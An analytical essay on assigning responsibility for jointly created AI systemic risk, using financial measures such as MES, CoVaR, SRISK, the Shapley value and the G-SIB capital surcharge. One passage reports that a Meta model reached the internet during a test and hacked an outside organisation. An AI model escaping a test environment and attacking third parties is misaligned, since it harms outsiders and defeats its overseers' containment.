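# Should individual AI developers be held responsible for systemic risks they create together?

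## What it means to be responsible for a risk that several firms create

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails or suffers serious damage because its parts are linked or share weaknesses. The term comes from finance and became prominent after the 2007–2009 crisis, when regulators began to identify firms whose failure would hurt everyone else and to put extra duties on them. Lawmakers now also use the term for artificial intelligence (the European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition), and some want similar duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current AI models or ones close to them. In both fields, several firms create the risk together. Each can blame the others, and often nobody can say how much of the risk any one of them contributes.

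### Systemic risk and externalities in finance

The usual definition of a systemic event comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), a paper that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national financial regulators) wrote for the G20 governments. The paper defines a systemic event as a disruption to financial services, such as lending and payments, that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A fall in share prices, however large, does not qualify unless it also disrupts a financial service.

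The events of 2008 met both conditions. American house prices fell, and securities built from mortgages, held by banks and funds around the world, lost value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, a money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay investors in full, and investors pulled their money out of other funds too. Lenders could not tell which borrower would fail next. At the height of the panic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023), market participants would not engage in even routine transactions. The textbook chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "domino" model, in which one firm's failure brings down another, as Lehman's did the fund, from a "tsunami" model, in which one shock hits many firms at once, as the fall in house prices did.

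Each of these firms had good reason to stay solvent, and many thought they were being careful. But a firm can be safe by its own measures and still endanger others. Suppose ten banks each hold $100 million of the same bond, bought with $8 million of their own money and $92 million of borrowed money. One bank sells to cut its risk. The sale pushes the price down by 3%, so the other nine lose $3 million each. Two of them get nervous and sell as well, and the price drops by another 6 points. The seven banks still holding the bond have now each lost $9 million, which is more than the $8 million they put in, so they are insolvent. The first seller acted prudently, but its sale cost the other banks $27 million before any of them sold, and none of that loss appeared in its own accounts.

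Economists call such a cost, which an actor's choices impose on others and the actor does not pay, an externality. The IMF, BIS and FSB treated externalities as fundamental to the definition of systemic risk, since each institution has an incentive to manage its own risk and return but not necessarily its effect on the system. They added two observations that matter for dividing responsibility among firms. Institutions that are individually small can be collectively significant if they get into distress at the same time, and systemic importance changes with the economic environment. In a calm year, other buyers would have taken the first bank's bonds at close to the full price, and the same sale would have hurt nobody. A firm's contribution to systemic risk therefore changes with what everyone else is holding and doing.

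### Two risks under one name

"Systemic AI risk" can mean harm that AI systems do, for instance when attackers use them to break into hospitals or payment networks. It can also mean economic damage if a large AI company collapses or investors lose faith in the whole industry.

Officials often raise both concerns together. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20 finance ministers. According to the FSB's (2026) summary of the letter, his most immediate concern about frontier models was their effect on cyber risk. He warned that such models may "alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and that many institutions depend on the same few suppliers (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). But the letter also covered investors who borrow to buy highly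 valued shares, and the growing investment of AI companies and large technology corporations in one another (quoted at more length in Roland, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, 2026). These financial risks would exist even if every AI model worked as intended.

Survey figures also combine different kinds of AI risk. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that about 87% of the contacts whom the US Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their concerns were cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a possible slowdown in AI earnings, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many fear the models and how many fear the debts.

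Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr put AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets at more than $3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* describes a build-out that already involves many industries, lenders and markets. Kansas City Fed president Jeff Schmid has asked whether AI is becoming "too big to fail", a phrase for a company that a government feels it must rescue, according to Stanciuc's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big’* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff argues in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that companies and investors may be gambling on a bailout like those of 2008, and he wants Congress to rule one out in advance.

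The risk from a developer's models and the risk from its financial failure can arise in different companies. A developer with modest revenue and no debt could release a model that turns novices into competent hackers, while one with enormous debts could sell harmless products, go bankrupt and cause its lenders to fail. The remedies also differ, because extra capital helps a company absorb losses but does very little to stop its model from helping an intruder. The main subject here is the harm that AI systems do. Precedents from banking therefore need some care, because a bank does most of its systemic damage by failing, whereas an AI developer could do its damage while its business is thriving.

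### How developers create a risk together

Some AI risks that spread widely still have one obvious source. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of a single model that hundreds of applications depend on from connected failures of several models. There is little doubt about whose model it was if only one failed. Attribution, which means stating how much of a joint risk or harm is due to one firm, becomes hard when there are several. Developers can come to share a risk in this way by at least three routes.

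One is correlated failure, in which several firms or models fail together because they share a weakness, supplier, method or data source. Barr's example, in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), is a market where traders rely on a small group of AI models with overlapping training data. The models could react to news in similar ways, and one common flaw could then disrupt trading far beyond any single firm. (Barr added that few traders yet let generative AI trade on its own.)

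There is some evidence that models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The error on each question was the model's stated probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning from human feedback and a common basic architecture.

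That number can overstate how much weakness the models share. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both, even though they share only ignorance. Even good forecasters who never met would miss the same surprising events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Different choices can drastically change the conclusion. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The study behind the number supports the claim that different developers' models often miss the same questions in the same direction, but it does not measure how much of that any one developer caused.

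Firms can also create a risk through accumulation, when each contribution is too small to matter but the total is not. For example, a dozen data centres in one region might each draw power and cooling water within their permits, but together leave the river low in a dry summer. Meter readings would show each operator's share of the use, though perhaps not the share that matters. *Expert Assessment* (2025) defines AI's systemic environmental risks as harms that come less from direct resource use than from interactions between AI and the social and ecological systems around it, and nobody has a comparable way to measure each firm's share of those harms.

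Competition is the third route. Suppose two developers have each finished a model, and three more months of testing would remove a serious flaw. The market is worth 100. If they release at the same time they get 50 each; a developer that releases first gets 70 and leaves 30 for the other. An untested release causes expected harm of 40, of which the developer pays 5 and the public bears 35. One developer's result, after paying for its part of the harm, is then:

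| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 50 | 30 |
| Developer skips testing | 65 | 45 |

Each developer does better by 15 if it skips testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip, and each ends up with 45 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had tested, while the public loses 70. A rule that binds both developers leaves everyone better off. A rule that binds only one still halves the public's loss, but it costs that developer 15 and its rival gains 20. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the law made each developer pay more than 20 of the 40 in harm it causes, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But making developers pay requires tracing harm back to a particular release, and correlated failure and accumulation both make that harder.

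### Cause, blame and duty

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in these debates. It can mean that a firm caused part of the harm, that it deserves blame, or that it is the right party to carry a duty, even if it caused no harm and did nothing wrong.

In the summer of 2026, one testing vendor was reportedly involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). In Meta's case, a model reached the internet during a test and hacked an outside organisation, and Meta attributed this to a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

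The break-in would not have happened if the vendor had kept the test sealed, or if Meta's model had not attacked a real organisation. A natural way to measure each party's share of the harm is its marginal contribution, which is the total harm with that party minus the total without it. By that measure, Meta and the vendor each caused 100% of the harm, so their shares add up to 200%. Blame depends on other facts, such as what each party knew and whether it took reasonable care, and Meta's statement is the account of an interested party. It is easier to assign the duty to check that the next test environment is closed, because both companies are able to do so. A regulator could require this of both now without settling who caused what.

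Regulators can also set limits for water polluters without knowing how much of the harm each one caused. Suppose a river can carry 10 units of a chemical a day before its fish die, and eight plants discharge 2 units each. The total is 16, and the fish die. Without any one plant the total would be 14 and the fish would still die, so each plant's marginal contribution to the loss is zero, although together they caused all of it. Other rules can divide the loss among the plants. The Shapley value, for example, averages each plant's marginal contribution over every order in which the plants could have arrived, and gives each an eighth. But applying these rules requires knowing the plants' discharges and the river's limit, and in a real river the limit changes with the season and with whatever else is in the water. A regulator can still order every plant to discharge no more than 1 unit. If it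 does not know that the river can carry 10, it can require each plant to reduce its discharge to the level that good equipment achieves.

American regulators did roughly this with water pollution. Under a 1972 law, the Environmental Protection Agency set industry-wide discharge limits for makers of inorganic chemicals. The limits tightened in stages for existing plants, and permits applied them to individual outlets. The manufacturers' challenge reached the US Supreme Court in 1977 as *du Pont v. Train*. An inspector can enforce such a limit by measuring what a plant discharges, without tracing any particular harm to that plant.

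This kind of rule does not cap the total, so an eleventh plant discharging 1 unit would kill the fish again even if every plant complied. A uniform limit may also cost one plant far more than another. And because the rule is an obligation, a duty that applies before any harm occurs, it does not settle who pays for the fish already dead, which is a matter of liability. Unlike a duty to test or report, a payment requires setting an amount for each firm, though that amount need not be a measured share of the harm.

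*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sought the judgments of 272 experts. Participants placed primary responsibility for addressing most risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, although they considered other groups more vulnerable. The study compares this to aviation, where passengers are most exposed to a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Because it is a survey of opinion, it cannot show that duties on developers would work. But it bases developers' responsibility on their closeness to design decisions, which doesn't require estimating each developer's share of the risk.

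*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of rules in the AI Act that trace an action from the model's provider to the business using it and the person overseeing it, and give each the responsibility it can bear. But it argues that responsibility should also extend back to the many people whose judgment went into the model. That seems right for blame, since it would be odd to condemn a company without asking who decided what. A company can have a duty to test before anyone answers that question, but tracing the decisions would help show whether the duty falls on someone with the power to change the outcome.

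Rules for joint risks differ enormously in detail, but four questions make them comparable: what the regulator measures, which firms it singles out, what those firms must do, and what happened once their lawyers, lobbyists and accountants responded to the rule. For the chemical plants, the agency measured discharges, covered a whole class of plants, required each to stay under a limit, and won in court.

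## Measuring how much risk one bank adds to the system

Unlike a chemical plant's discharge, a bank's effect on the financial system can't be metered directly. After 2008, economists used daily share prices and quarterly balance sheets to build dozens of contribution measures, which are numbers meant to express one firm's share of, or effect on, system-wide risk. They had one recent crisis to check their work against. Marginal expected shortfall, CoVaR, SRISK and the Shapley value cover most of the ideas in use, and they can produce very different results for the same bank.

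### Bad days for the market and bad days for the bank

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, borrowed their idea from risk management inside banks. Suppose a bank's managers want to know which trading desks account for its worst losses. The bank's return is the weighted sum of its desks' returns, so its average loss on its worst days is the weighted sum of what the desks lost on those same days. A desk that makes money when the rest of the bank is in trouble brings the total down, however erratic it looks by itself. Now treat the financial system as one big bank and each real bank as a desk. A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is then:

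MES = −(average return on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of days for the market)

The minus sign turns a loss into a positive number. A year has about 250 trading days, so a year of data leaves 12 or 13 days to average. The investment bank Bear Stearns had a result of 3.15% for the year to June 2007, the third highest among 102 large American financial firms, which averaged 1.63%. Nine months later Bear Stearns was close to collapse, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with government support.

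Across the 102 firms, those with a high MES before the crisis tended to lose more of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. The volatility of a firm's shares, a standard measure of its own risk, explained almost none of the differences in these losses. Leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity, explained about four times as much as MES did. The mortgage company Freddie Mac ranked 61st by MES but 2nd when Acharya and colleagues combined MES with leverage. They took the weights from the crisis itself, so nobody could have computed the combined ranking in June 2007. MES also predicted losses less well when they calculated it from data that ended a few months earlier, which is a problem for a regulator who has to give banks notice.

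Acharya and colleagues wanted a measure that could support a tax. Their model calculates the systemic part of a bank's tax by multiplying the probability of a crisis, the harm to the economy from each dollar of capital missing in a crisis, and the bank's expected capital shortfall in a crisis, then dividing by the cost of raising capital. For example, with that cost set to one, a 2% yearly chance of a crisis, $1.50 of harm per missing dollar and an expected shortfall of $10 billion, this part of the tax would be $300 million a year. Any error in the estimated shortfall changes the tax proportionally, so an estimate twice as high as it should be would double this part of the tax.

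MES starts from a bad day for the market. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, start from a bad day for the bank and look at the system. Their measure builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds only on some small fraction of days, such as 1%. CoVaR is the financial system's value at risk on condition that a particular bank is in some given state, and the contribution measure is a difference:

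ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the bank is at its own VaR) − (system's VaR when the bank has a median day)

People often shorten the name of this difference, ΔCoVaR, to CoVaR. To estimate it, researchers fit a line relating the bank's daily return to the system's one-in-a-hundred bad return. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.4, the bank's own one-in-a-hundred loss is 8%, and its shares don't move on a median day. Then ΔCoVaR is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 percentage points. The system's one-in-a-hundred loss is larger by that amount when the bank is in distress than on the bank's median day. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a bank's size, leverage and reliance on short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets predict its ΔCoVaR. A forecast using data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen in the crisis.

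Acharya and colleagues have a technical objection to CoVaR that shows how much the direction matters. Suppose two banks' shares have the same correlation with the market, but one bank's shares are four times as volatile. That bank loses four times as much on a bad day, but each point of its loss goes with only a quarter as large a fall in the system, because a given move in its shares is less informative about other banks. If returns are normally distributed, the two effects cancel exactly and both banks get the same CoVaR, while the volatile bank's MES is four times the other's.

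Both measures are based on how share prices move together, and neither can show why they do. The bank's losses may have caused the market to fall, the market's fall may have hurt the bank, or falling house prices may have hurt both.

### From falling shares to missing capital

A 50% fall in share value may be survivable for a firm with hardly any debt and fatal for one that has borrowed heavily. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, therefore convert the expected fall into missing capital. Their measure, SRISK, is the amount by which a firm's equity would fall short of a prudent level after a severe market decline:

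SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Here k is the prudent ratio of equity to assets, taken to be 8%. LRMES (long-run marginal expected shortfall) is the fraction of its equity value the firm would lose if the market fell by more than 10% in a month.

A bank with debt of 900 and equity of 100 has assets of 1,000. If the prudent ratio is 8%, it needs 80 of equity and has 20 to spare. If a crisis then halves the value of its equity, it has equity of 50 and assets of 950. It now needs 76 of equity, so it is short by 26. The formula gives the same answer: (0.08 × 900) − (0.92 × 100 × 0.5) = 72 − 46 = 26. If the equity fell by only 20%, the bank would still have a small surplus. If the prudent ratio were 10%, the shortfall after a 50% fall would be 45. Brownlees and Engle found that their rankings of firms barely changed within a reasonable range of ratios, although the shortfall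 amounts do change.

The debt and equity figures come from balance sheets and share prices. The expected fall is harder to estimate because the market rarely drops by more than 10% in a month. Brownlees and Engle fit a statistical model in which the volatility of the bank and the market, and the correlation between them, change from day to day. They use it to simulate many possible months, then average the bank's losses across those in which the market falls by more than 10%.

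The method had some success when applied to large American financial firms. In early 2005 it already ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers at the top. The sum of all positive shortfalls, a rough estimate of what it would cost to recapitalise the system in a crisis, stayed near $100 billion until July 2007 and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman's failure. SRISK from before March 2008 also modestly improved predictions of how much emergency support each firm later drew from the Federal Reserve. When Brownlees and Engle added it to a model that already included each firm's size, industry, volatility and recent losses, the model's fit rose from 18.2% to 21.5%.

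SRISK also failed badly in some cases. Until July 2007 it showed both Citigroup and the insurer AIG as adequately capitalised, and AIG's rescue in September 2008 was among the most dramatic of the crisis. SRISK leaves out commitments that do not appear on a firm's balance sheet, a limitation Brownlees and Engle acknowledge.

Seemingly small choices in the definition can also move a firm's share of the total enormously. Suppose a bank would be short by 10 in half of the simulated crises and have 30 to spare in the other half. SRISK averages the two, gets a surplus of 10, and records the bank's risk as zero. Migueis and Jiron (2020), in *SRISKv2*, point out that governments do not collect the spare 30 to pay for the missing 10. They count a surplus as zero before averaging, which gives this bank an expected shortfall of 5. For seven of the largest American banks in July 2019, the two versions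 compare as follows for the banks that changed most:

| Bank | SRISK, $ billion | Share of the seven | Revised SRISK, $ billion | Share of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 0 | 0% | 17.3 | 14.4% |
| Wells Fargo | 0 | 0% | 14.6 | 12.2% |
| Bank of America | 0 | 0% | 14.4 | 12.0% |
| Citigroup | 46.6 | 66.6% | 47.3 | 39.4% |

Migueis and Jiron chose a crisis scenario that would bring out the difference (a 20% market fall over 120 days), so the gap would often be smaller with other scenarios. Citigroup's own shortfall hardly changed, but its share of the total fell from two thirds to under two fifths because the other banks' figures rose. Anyone who charges firms by their share of a total therefore needs an accurate figure for every firm, including those that owe nothing.

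### Dividing the total among the banks

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, an article for the Bank for International Settlements, began with the risk of the whole system and looked for a fair way to divide it. They used the Shapley value, the rule that gave each of the eight river polluters an eighth of the loss. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had devised it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. For firms that share a risk it is:

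Shapley value = average, over all orders, of (risk of the group once the firm has joined − risk of the group just before)

Their worked example has three players who produce something useful together, and the arithmetic is the same for risk. Any player alone produces 4. A and B together produce 9, A and C produce 10, B and C produce 11, and all three produce 15. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then A adds 4, B raises the total from 4 to 9 and so adds 5, and C raises it from 9 to 15 and adds 6. There are six possible orders:

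| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Every row adds up to 15, so the averages do too (4.5 + 5 + 5.5 = 15). The players' marginal contributions to the full group (4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C) also happen to sum to 15, but the polluters' summed to zero, and those of Meta and its vendor summed to 200%. Shapley values always sum to the total. Identical players also get identical shares, and a player who never adds anything to any group gets nothing.

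For banks, Tarashev and colleagues replaced output with expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes for a group of banks. They then simulated banking systems so they could change one thing at a time.

In one simulation, 20 banks of equal size form two groups of ten, and each bank has a 0.1% chance of default (the "strongly capitalised" case). All the banks are exposed to a common factor, such as the state of the economy. Group B's exposure stays at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As group A's exposure rises from 0.3 to 0.7, its share of the system's risk rises from 44.0% to 60.4%, because its banks now tend to fail together and joint failures make up the worst 0.2% of outcomes. The system's total risk also rises, from 4.0% to 6.8% of the system's size. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that group B's measured contribution grew by a fifth, from about 2.2% to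 2.7% of the system's size, although its banks had changed nothing about their business.

A bank's share of systemic risk grows faster than its size. In a system of three big banks and 25 small ones, a big bank is a little over five times as large as a small one but accounts for about 18 times as much risk. The worst outcomes mostly involve the failure of at least one big bank, whereas a few small failures rarely take the system past the threshold. Tarashev and colleagues concluded that any systemic capital charge should rise faster than size, and that it should be higher for banks that resemble the typical bank. The second recommendation conflicts with ordinary prudence. A bank that spreads its investments more widely becomes safer by itself, but if every bank does so, they all end up with similar investments.

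In data on 20 real institutions from the end of 2007, no single characteristic was a good stand-in for the Shapley value. The largest institution contributed most to systemic risk, but the fourth-largest contributor was one of the smallest and the least exposed to the common factor. It ranked so high because its chance of default was high.

The method is hard to use in practice because it needs a risk estimate for every possible group of banks. Twenty banks can form 1,048,576 groups, counting the empty one, and many of these have never existed as banking systems. The estimates also depend on guesses about default probabilities and correlations. Tarashev and colleagues advised policymakers not to rely too heavily on exact values, and suggested sorting institutions into a few broad buckets. Regulators did adopt buckets, but they assign banks to them using a score based on indicators such as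 size.

### Taking part in a crisis and contributing to one

A bank can lose heavily in a crisis without having done much to cause it. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) therefore distinguishes a bank's participation in systemic events from its contribution to systemic risk. Participation is the losses the bank's own creditors can expect when the whole system is in trouble. Contribution also includes the losses the bank causes at other banks. Acharya and colleagues' approach and SRISK measure participation. The Shapley value can measure contribution, provided that removing a bank from a group also removes the risk it passes on to others.

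Drehmann and Tarashev's example has nine banks of equal size. With no loans between them, the system's expected shortfall is 4.01% of its size, and each bank accounts for 0.45 percentage points. If one bank at the center of the network borrows from four of the others, its failure may cause them to fail too, and the total rises to 4.95%. Under the participation approach, the lenders look slightly riskier than the borrower, at 0.66 points each against 0.64, because their depositors lose money when the loans go bad. Under the contribution approach, the borrower accounts for 0.90 points and each lender for 0.56.

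The starkest case is a clearing house, which borrows from some banks and lends to others. It has no outside creditors, so its participation is zero by construction. Its contribution is 0.22 because it passes failures from the banks that borrow to the banks that lend, but a regulator who relied on participation would overlook it.

The two approaches suit different purposes. A fair insurance premium would cover participation, so that measure makes sense for a fund that compensates creditors after a crisis. A charge for endangering others should be based on contribution, but the contribution figure depends on a moral choice that data can't settle. The Shapley value splits the extra risk of a loan equally between borrower and lender because the risk disappears if either is absent. (For the same reason, it would split responsibility for the break-in at the end of Meta's test equally between Meta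 and the vendor.) Someone who thinks the borrower should have known better, or that the lender should have checked, will want a different split.

### How often the measures can single out a bank

Even if a regulator settles on one measure and accepts all its assumptions, it still has to estimate the number from a few years of data. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) tested how much of a problem this estimation alone would be for MES and CoVaR in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*

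They assumed, in both measures' favor, that each would rank the banks correctly with unlimited data, so errors could come only from having too little data. They took the 200 largest American financial firms in each year, used daily returns from 1974 to 2012 in five-year windows, and counted the top 10%, or 20 firms, as systemically risky. For each window they generated 1,000 alternative histories by reshuffling blocks of 40 days, then recalculated every firm's score and rank in each one. If a firm was in the top 20 in at least 900 histories, they called it guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. A measure's reliability is the number of guilty firms divided by 20.

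On average, reliability was 39% for MES and 6% for CoVaR, which means MES could be used to reliably identify about eight of the 20 risky firms and CoVaR about one. Much of the gap probably comes from how few days of data each measure uses. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, so MES at the 5% level averages about 63 of them, while CoVaR at the 1% level depends heavily on a dozen or so extreme days. Counting the top 25% of firms as risky raised reliability only to 54% for MES and 21% for CoVaR.

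By either measure, the highest-ranked firm could nearly always be placed in the top 20. Firms further down the list were harder to classify, and some of that uncertainty is unavoidable. A firm right at the cut-off will fall inside the top 20 in about half of the histories, whatever the measure, so no measure can reliably show that it belongs there. Ten times as much data would reduce the number of firms in doubt, but it would mean using data from as far back as 1974, and a bank's business then is a poor guide to its business today.

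### When targeting named banks beats a rule for all

Whether 39% is good enough depends on what the regulator could do instead. Danielsson and colleagues compare two policies. A blanket rule makes every bank hold high capital, which they assume removes the risk of a crisis entirely. A targeted rule applies only to banks proven to be risky, so the others could still cause a crisis.

Let C be the expected yearly cost of crises if no risky bank holds high capital, and K the yearly cost to the economy if all banks hold it. Let p be the proportion of banks that are risky and r the proportion of risky banks that the regulator can prove guilty. The blanket rule costs K. Under the targeted rule, the missed banks leave a crisis cost of (1 − r) × C, and the convicted banks hold capital that costs r × p × K. Targeting is at least as good when

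(1 − r) × C + r × p × K ≤ K

Moving the terms with r to one side gives C − K ≤ r × (C − pK), and therefore

r ≥ (C − K) / (C − pK)

The cost estimates come from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. Crises with moderately long-lasting effects cost an expected 2.64% of annual output, and raising every bank's capital to 15% of assets costs 0.72%. With 10% of banks risky, the threshold is (2.64 − 0.72) / (2.64 − 0.072), or 75%. Neither measure comes close. At MES's 39%, the same formula puts the targeted rule's yearly cost at about 1.65% of output, more than double the blanket rule's 0.72%. Targeting on such weak evidence would still be better than doing nothing, which costs 2.64%.

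The threshold depends far more on the two costs than on the proportion of risky banks. Raising that proportion from 1% to 25% only moves the threshold from 73% to 78%.

| Cost of high capital | Crisis with no lasting effects (0.8% of output) | Moderate lasting effects (2.64%) | Large lasting effects (6.62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the base estimate (0.36%) | 58% | 88% | 95% |
| Base estimate (0.72%) | 11% | 75% | 90% |
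| Half as much again (1.08%) | 0% | 62% | 85% |

So the case for imposing a precaution on everyone is stronger when the possible catastrophe is worse and the precaution is less burdensome. That seems right, and it does not depend on anything specific to banks.

The demand for proof, a premise about law and politics, matters even more than the costs. On the figures above, for every 1% of banks that are risky and hold low capital, the expected loss is 0.264% of output a year. Requiring high capital at 1% of banks costs 0.0072% of output a year. Exempting a risky bank is therefore about 37 times as expensive as imposing the requirement on a safe one. A regulator who cared only about total cost would impose it on any bank with more than about a 3% chance of being risky and exempt the rest. If the probabilities were accurate, this would never cost more than the blanket rule and would usually cost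 less.

Danielsson and colleagues demand 90% instead, a figure they take from a survey in which most American federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at that level or higher. They argue that a firm singled out as systemic is at a disadvantage to its rivals and will fight, as the insurer MetLife was doing in court when they wrote. They assume a blanket rule needs no such proof because it doesn't put any firm at a disadvantage to its peers. It is fair to expect a firm that is singled out to fight, but it is not obvious why a regulator imposing a capital requirement should have to meet the standard of proof for sending someone to prison.

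Their formula also treats all risky banks as equally dangerous, so missing the twentieth does as much harm as missing the first. If the eight firms that MES can identify as risky carried about 74% of the danger, targeting them would match the blanket rule. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK is highly concentrated, which makes this more plausible. But plain MES doesn't account for size, so those eight firms may not be the eight that matter most. Brownlees and Engle don't regard MES by itself as a measure of systemic risk. A measure that includes size and debt might well give steadier rankings, since a regulator can read those off a balance sheet. Danielsson and colleagues expect more complicated measures to have more estimation error, but they did not test SRISK.

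### Rankings as evidence for judgement

People who use these measures can also reply that they never meant them to prove a bank's responsibility. A ranking can tell supervisors which banks to examine first or put through a stress test, and a supervisor with access to a bank's books can then check whether it is as risky as the ranking suggests. Danielsson and colleagues concede that reliability may matter less if models only inform a regulator's judgement. But they doubt that this judgement would be worth much, because regulators cannot observe a bank's contribution directly, have few crises to learn from, and can have their decisions challenged by the firms they designate.

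Older data can at least partly make up for the shortage of crises. In *Back to the Future*, Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2018) collected share prices and balance sheets for New York banks from 1866 to 1933. This was before federal deposit insurance, when depositors who feared for a bank took their money out. For each of the period's eight panics, they checked whether a bank's CoVaR and SRISK beforehand predicted how much it would lose in deposits.

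The rankings predicted fairly well which banks would suffer. Up to six months before a panic, CoVaR and SRISK added information beyond what size, leverage and ordinary measures of market risk gave. They correlated significantly with deposit losses in six of the eight panics. However, size alone did about as well in simple correlations, and leverage, so important in 2007, did not predict deposit losses at all. The measures were also useful mainly during recessions and had little or no predictive power during expansions, when a regulator would find it easiest to make banks raise capital.

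Predicting when a panic would come was much harder, and there was only weak evidence that either measure could do it. The dollar estimates were even less reliable. Except in the Great Depression, SRISK gave biased estimates of how much capital banks turned out to lack, partly because the result depends on how severe a market fall the researcher assumes. A supervisor could still have used these numbers to decide which banks to visit, but Acharya and colleagues' tax would have needed accurate dollar amounts.

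Such a test is also limited, even with eight panics, because deposit losses show only which banks suffered. Like the share-price falls and emergency support that researchers used to check their measures against 2008, they are evidence about participation. Drehmann and Tarashev's clearing house has no depositors, so it would have shown no deposit losses in any of the eight panics, however many failures it had carried from one bank to another.

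## The capital surcharge on the largest banks

In 2011 the Basel Committee agreed on a capital surcharge for global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The surcharge is extra loss-absorbing equity that a bank must hold because its failure would hurt others. The Committee chose to rank banks by a score built from quantities they report, such as loans, payments and derivatives, although it could have used CoVaR, which already existed, or another market-based measure. Its *Global Systemically Important Banks* (2011) gives the reasons: the models were at an early stage and might not be robust, while a set of indicators was simpler and covered more of the ways a bank can matter. The Committee also decided to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it was to fail.

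The worry about robustness looks justified, given how few risky banks MES and CoVaR could reliably identify. A reported score is also more practical because a bank can calculate it from its own books and an examiner can check it, whereas a score based on share prices may change because of news about another company. However, the Committee gave its five categories equal weight as a matter of judgement, without deriving the weights from evidence about crises, so a score can measure those categories accurately and still be a poor guide to danger.

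### From a balance sheet to a surcharge

The American version dates from 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes amending it and explains how it works now. Each large bank first calculates a "method 1" score from twelve indicators in five categories. It divides its amount of each indicator by a global total for large banks, then multiplies by the indicator's weight and by 10,000 to get points. Each category has a weight of one fifth, so a bank with 3% of the global total for size gets 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 60 points for size.

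Here is the calculation for an invented bank:

| Category | Examples of what it counts | Bank's share of the global total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, securities and commitments | 3% | 60 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | 3% | 60 |
| Substitutability | Payments handled, assets held for clients | 4% | 80 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value | 3% | 60 |
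| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and debts abroad | 2% | 40 |
| Total | | | 300 |

A bank with 130 points or more is a G-SIB. The substitutability category can contribute at most 100 points; without that cap, a bank that specialises in payments or safekeeping could score very highly on that business alone. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229. It rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points until it reaches 2.5%, then rises faster. Risk-weighted assets count each asset according to its risk, so a government bond might count for nothing and an ordinary corporate loan in full. With 300 points, the invented bank has a method 1 surcharge of 1.5%.

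Every American G-SIB must then calculate a second score, using method 2. This method keeps four of the categories but multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a global total. Each $100 billion of total exposure adds about 4.4 points, whatever other banks do. The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients so that a bank could predict its surcharge and lower it by its own actions. Under method 1, by contrast, a bank that shrinks by 5% while its competitors shrink by 10% ends up with a higher score.

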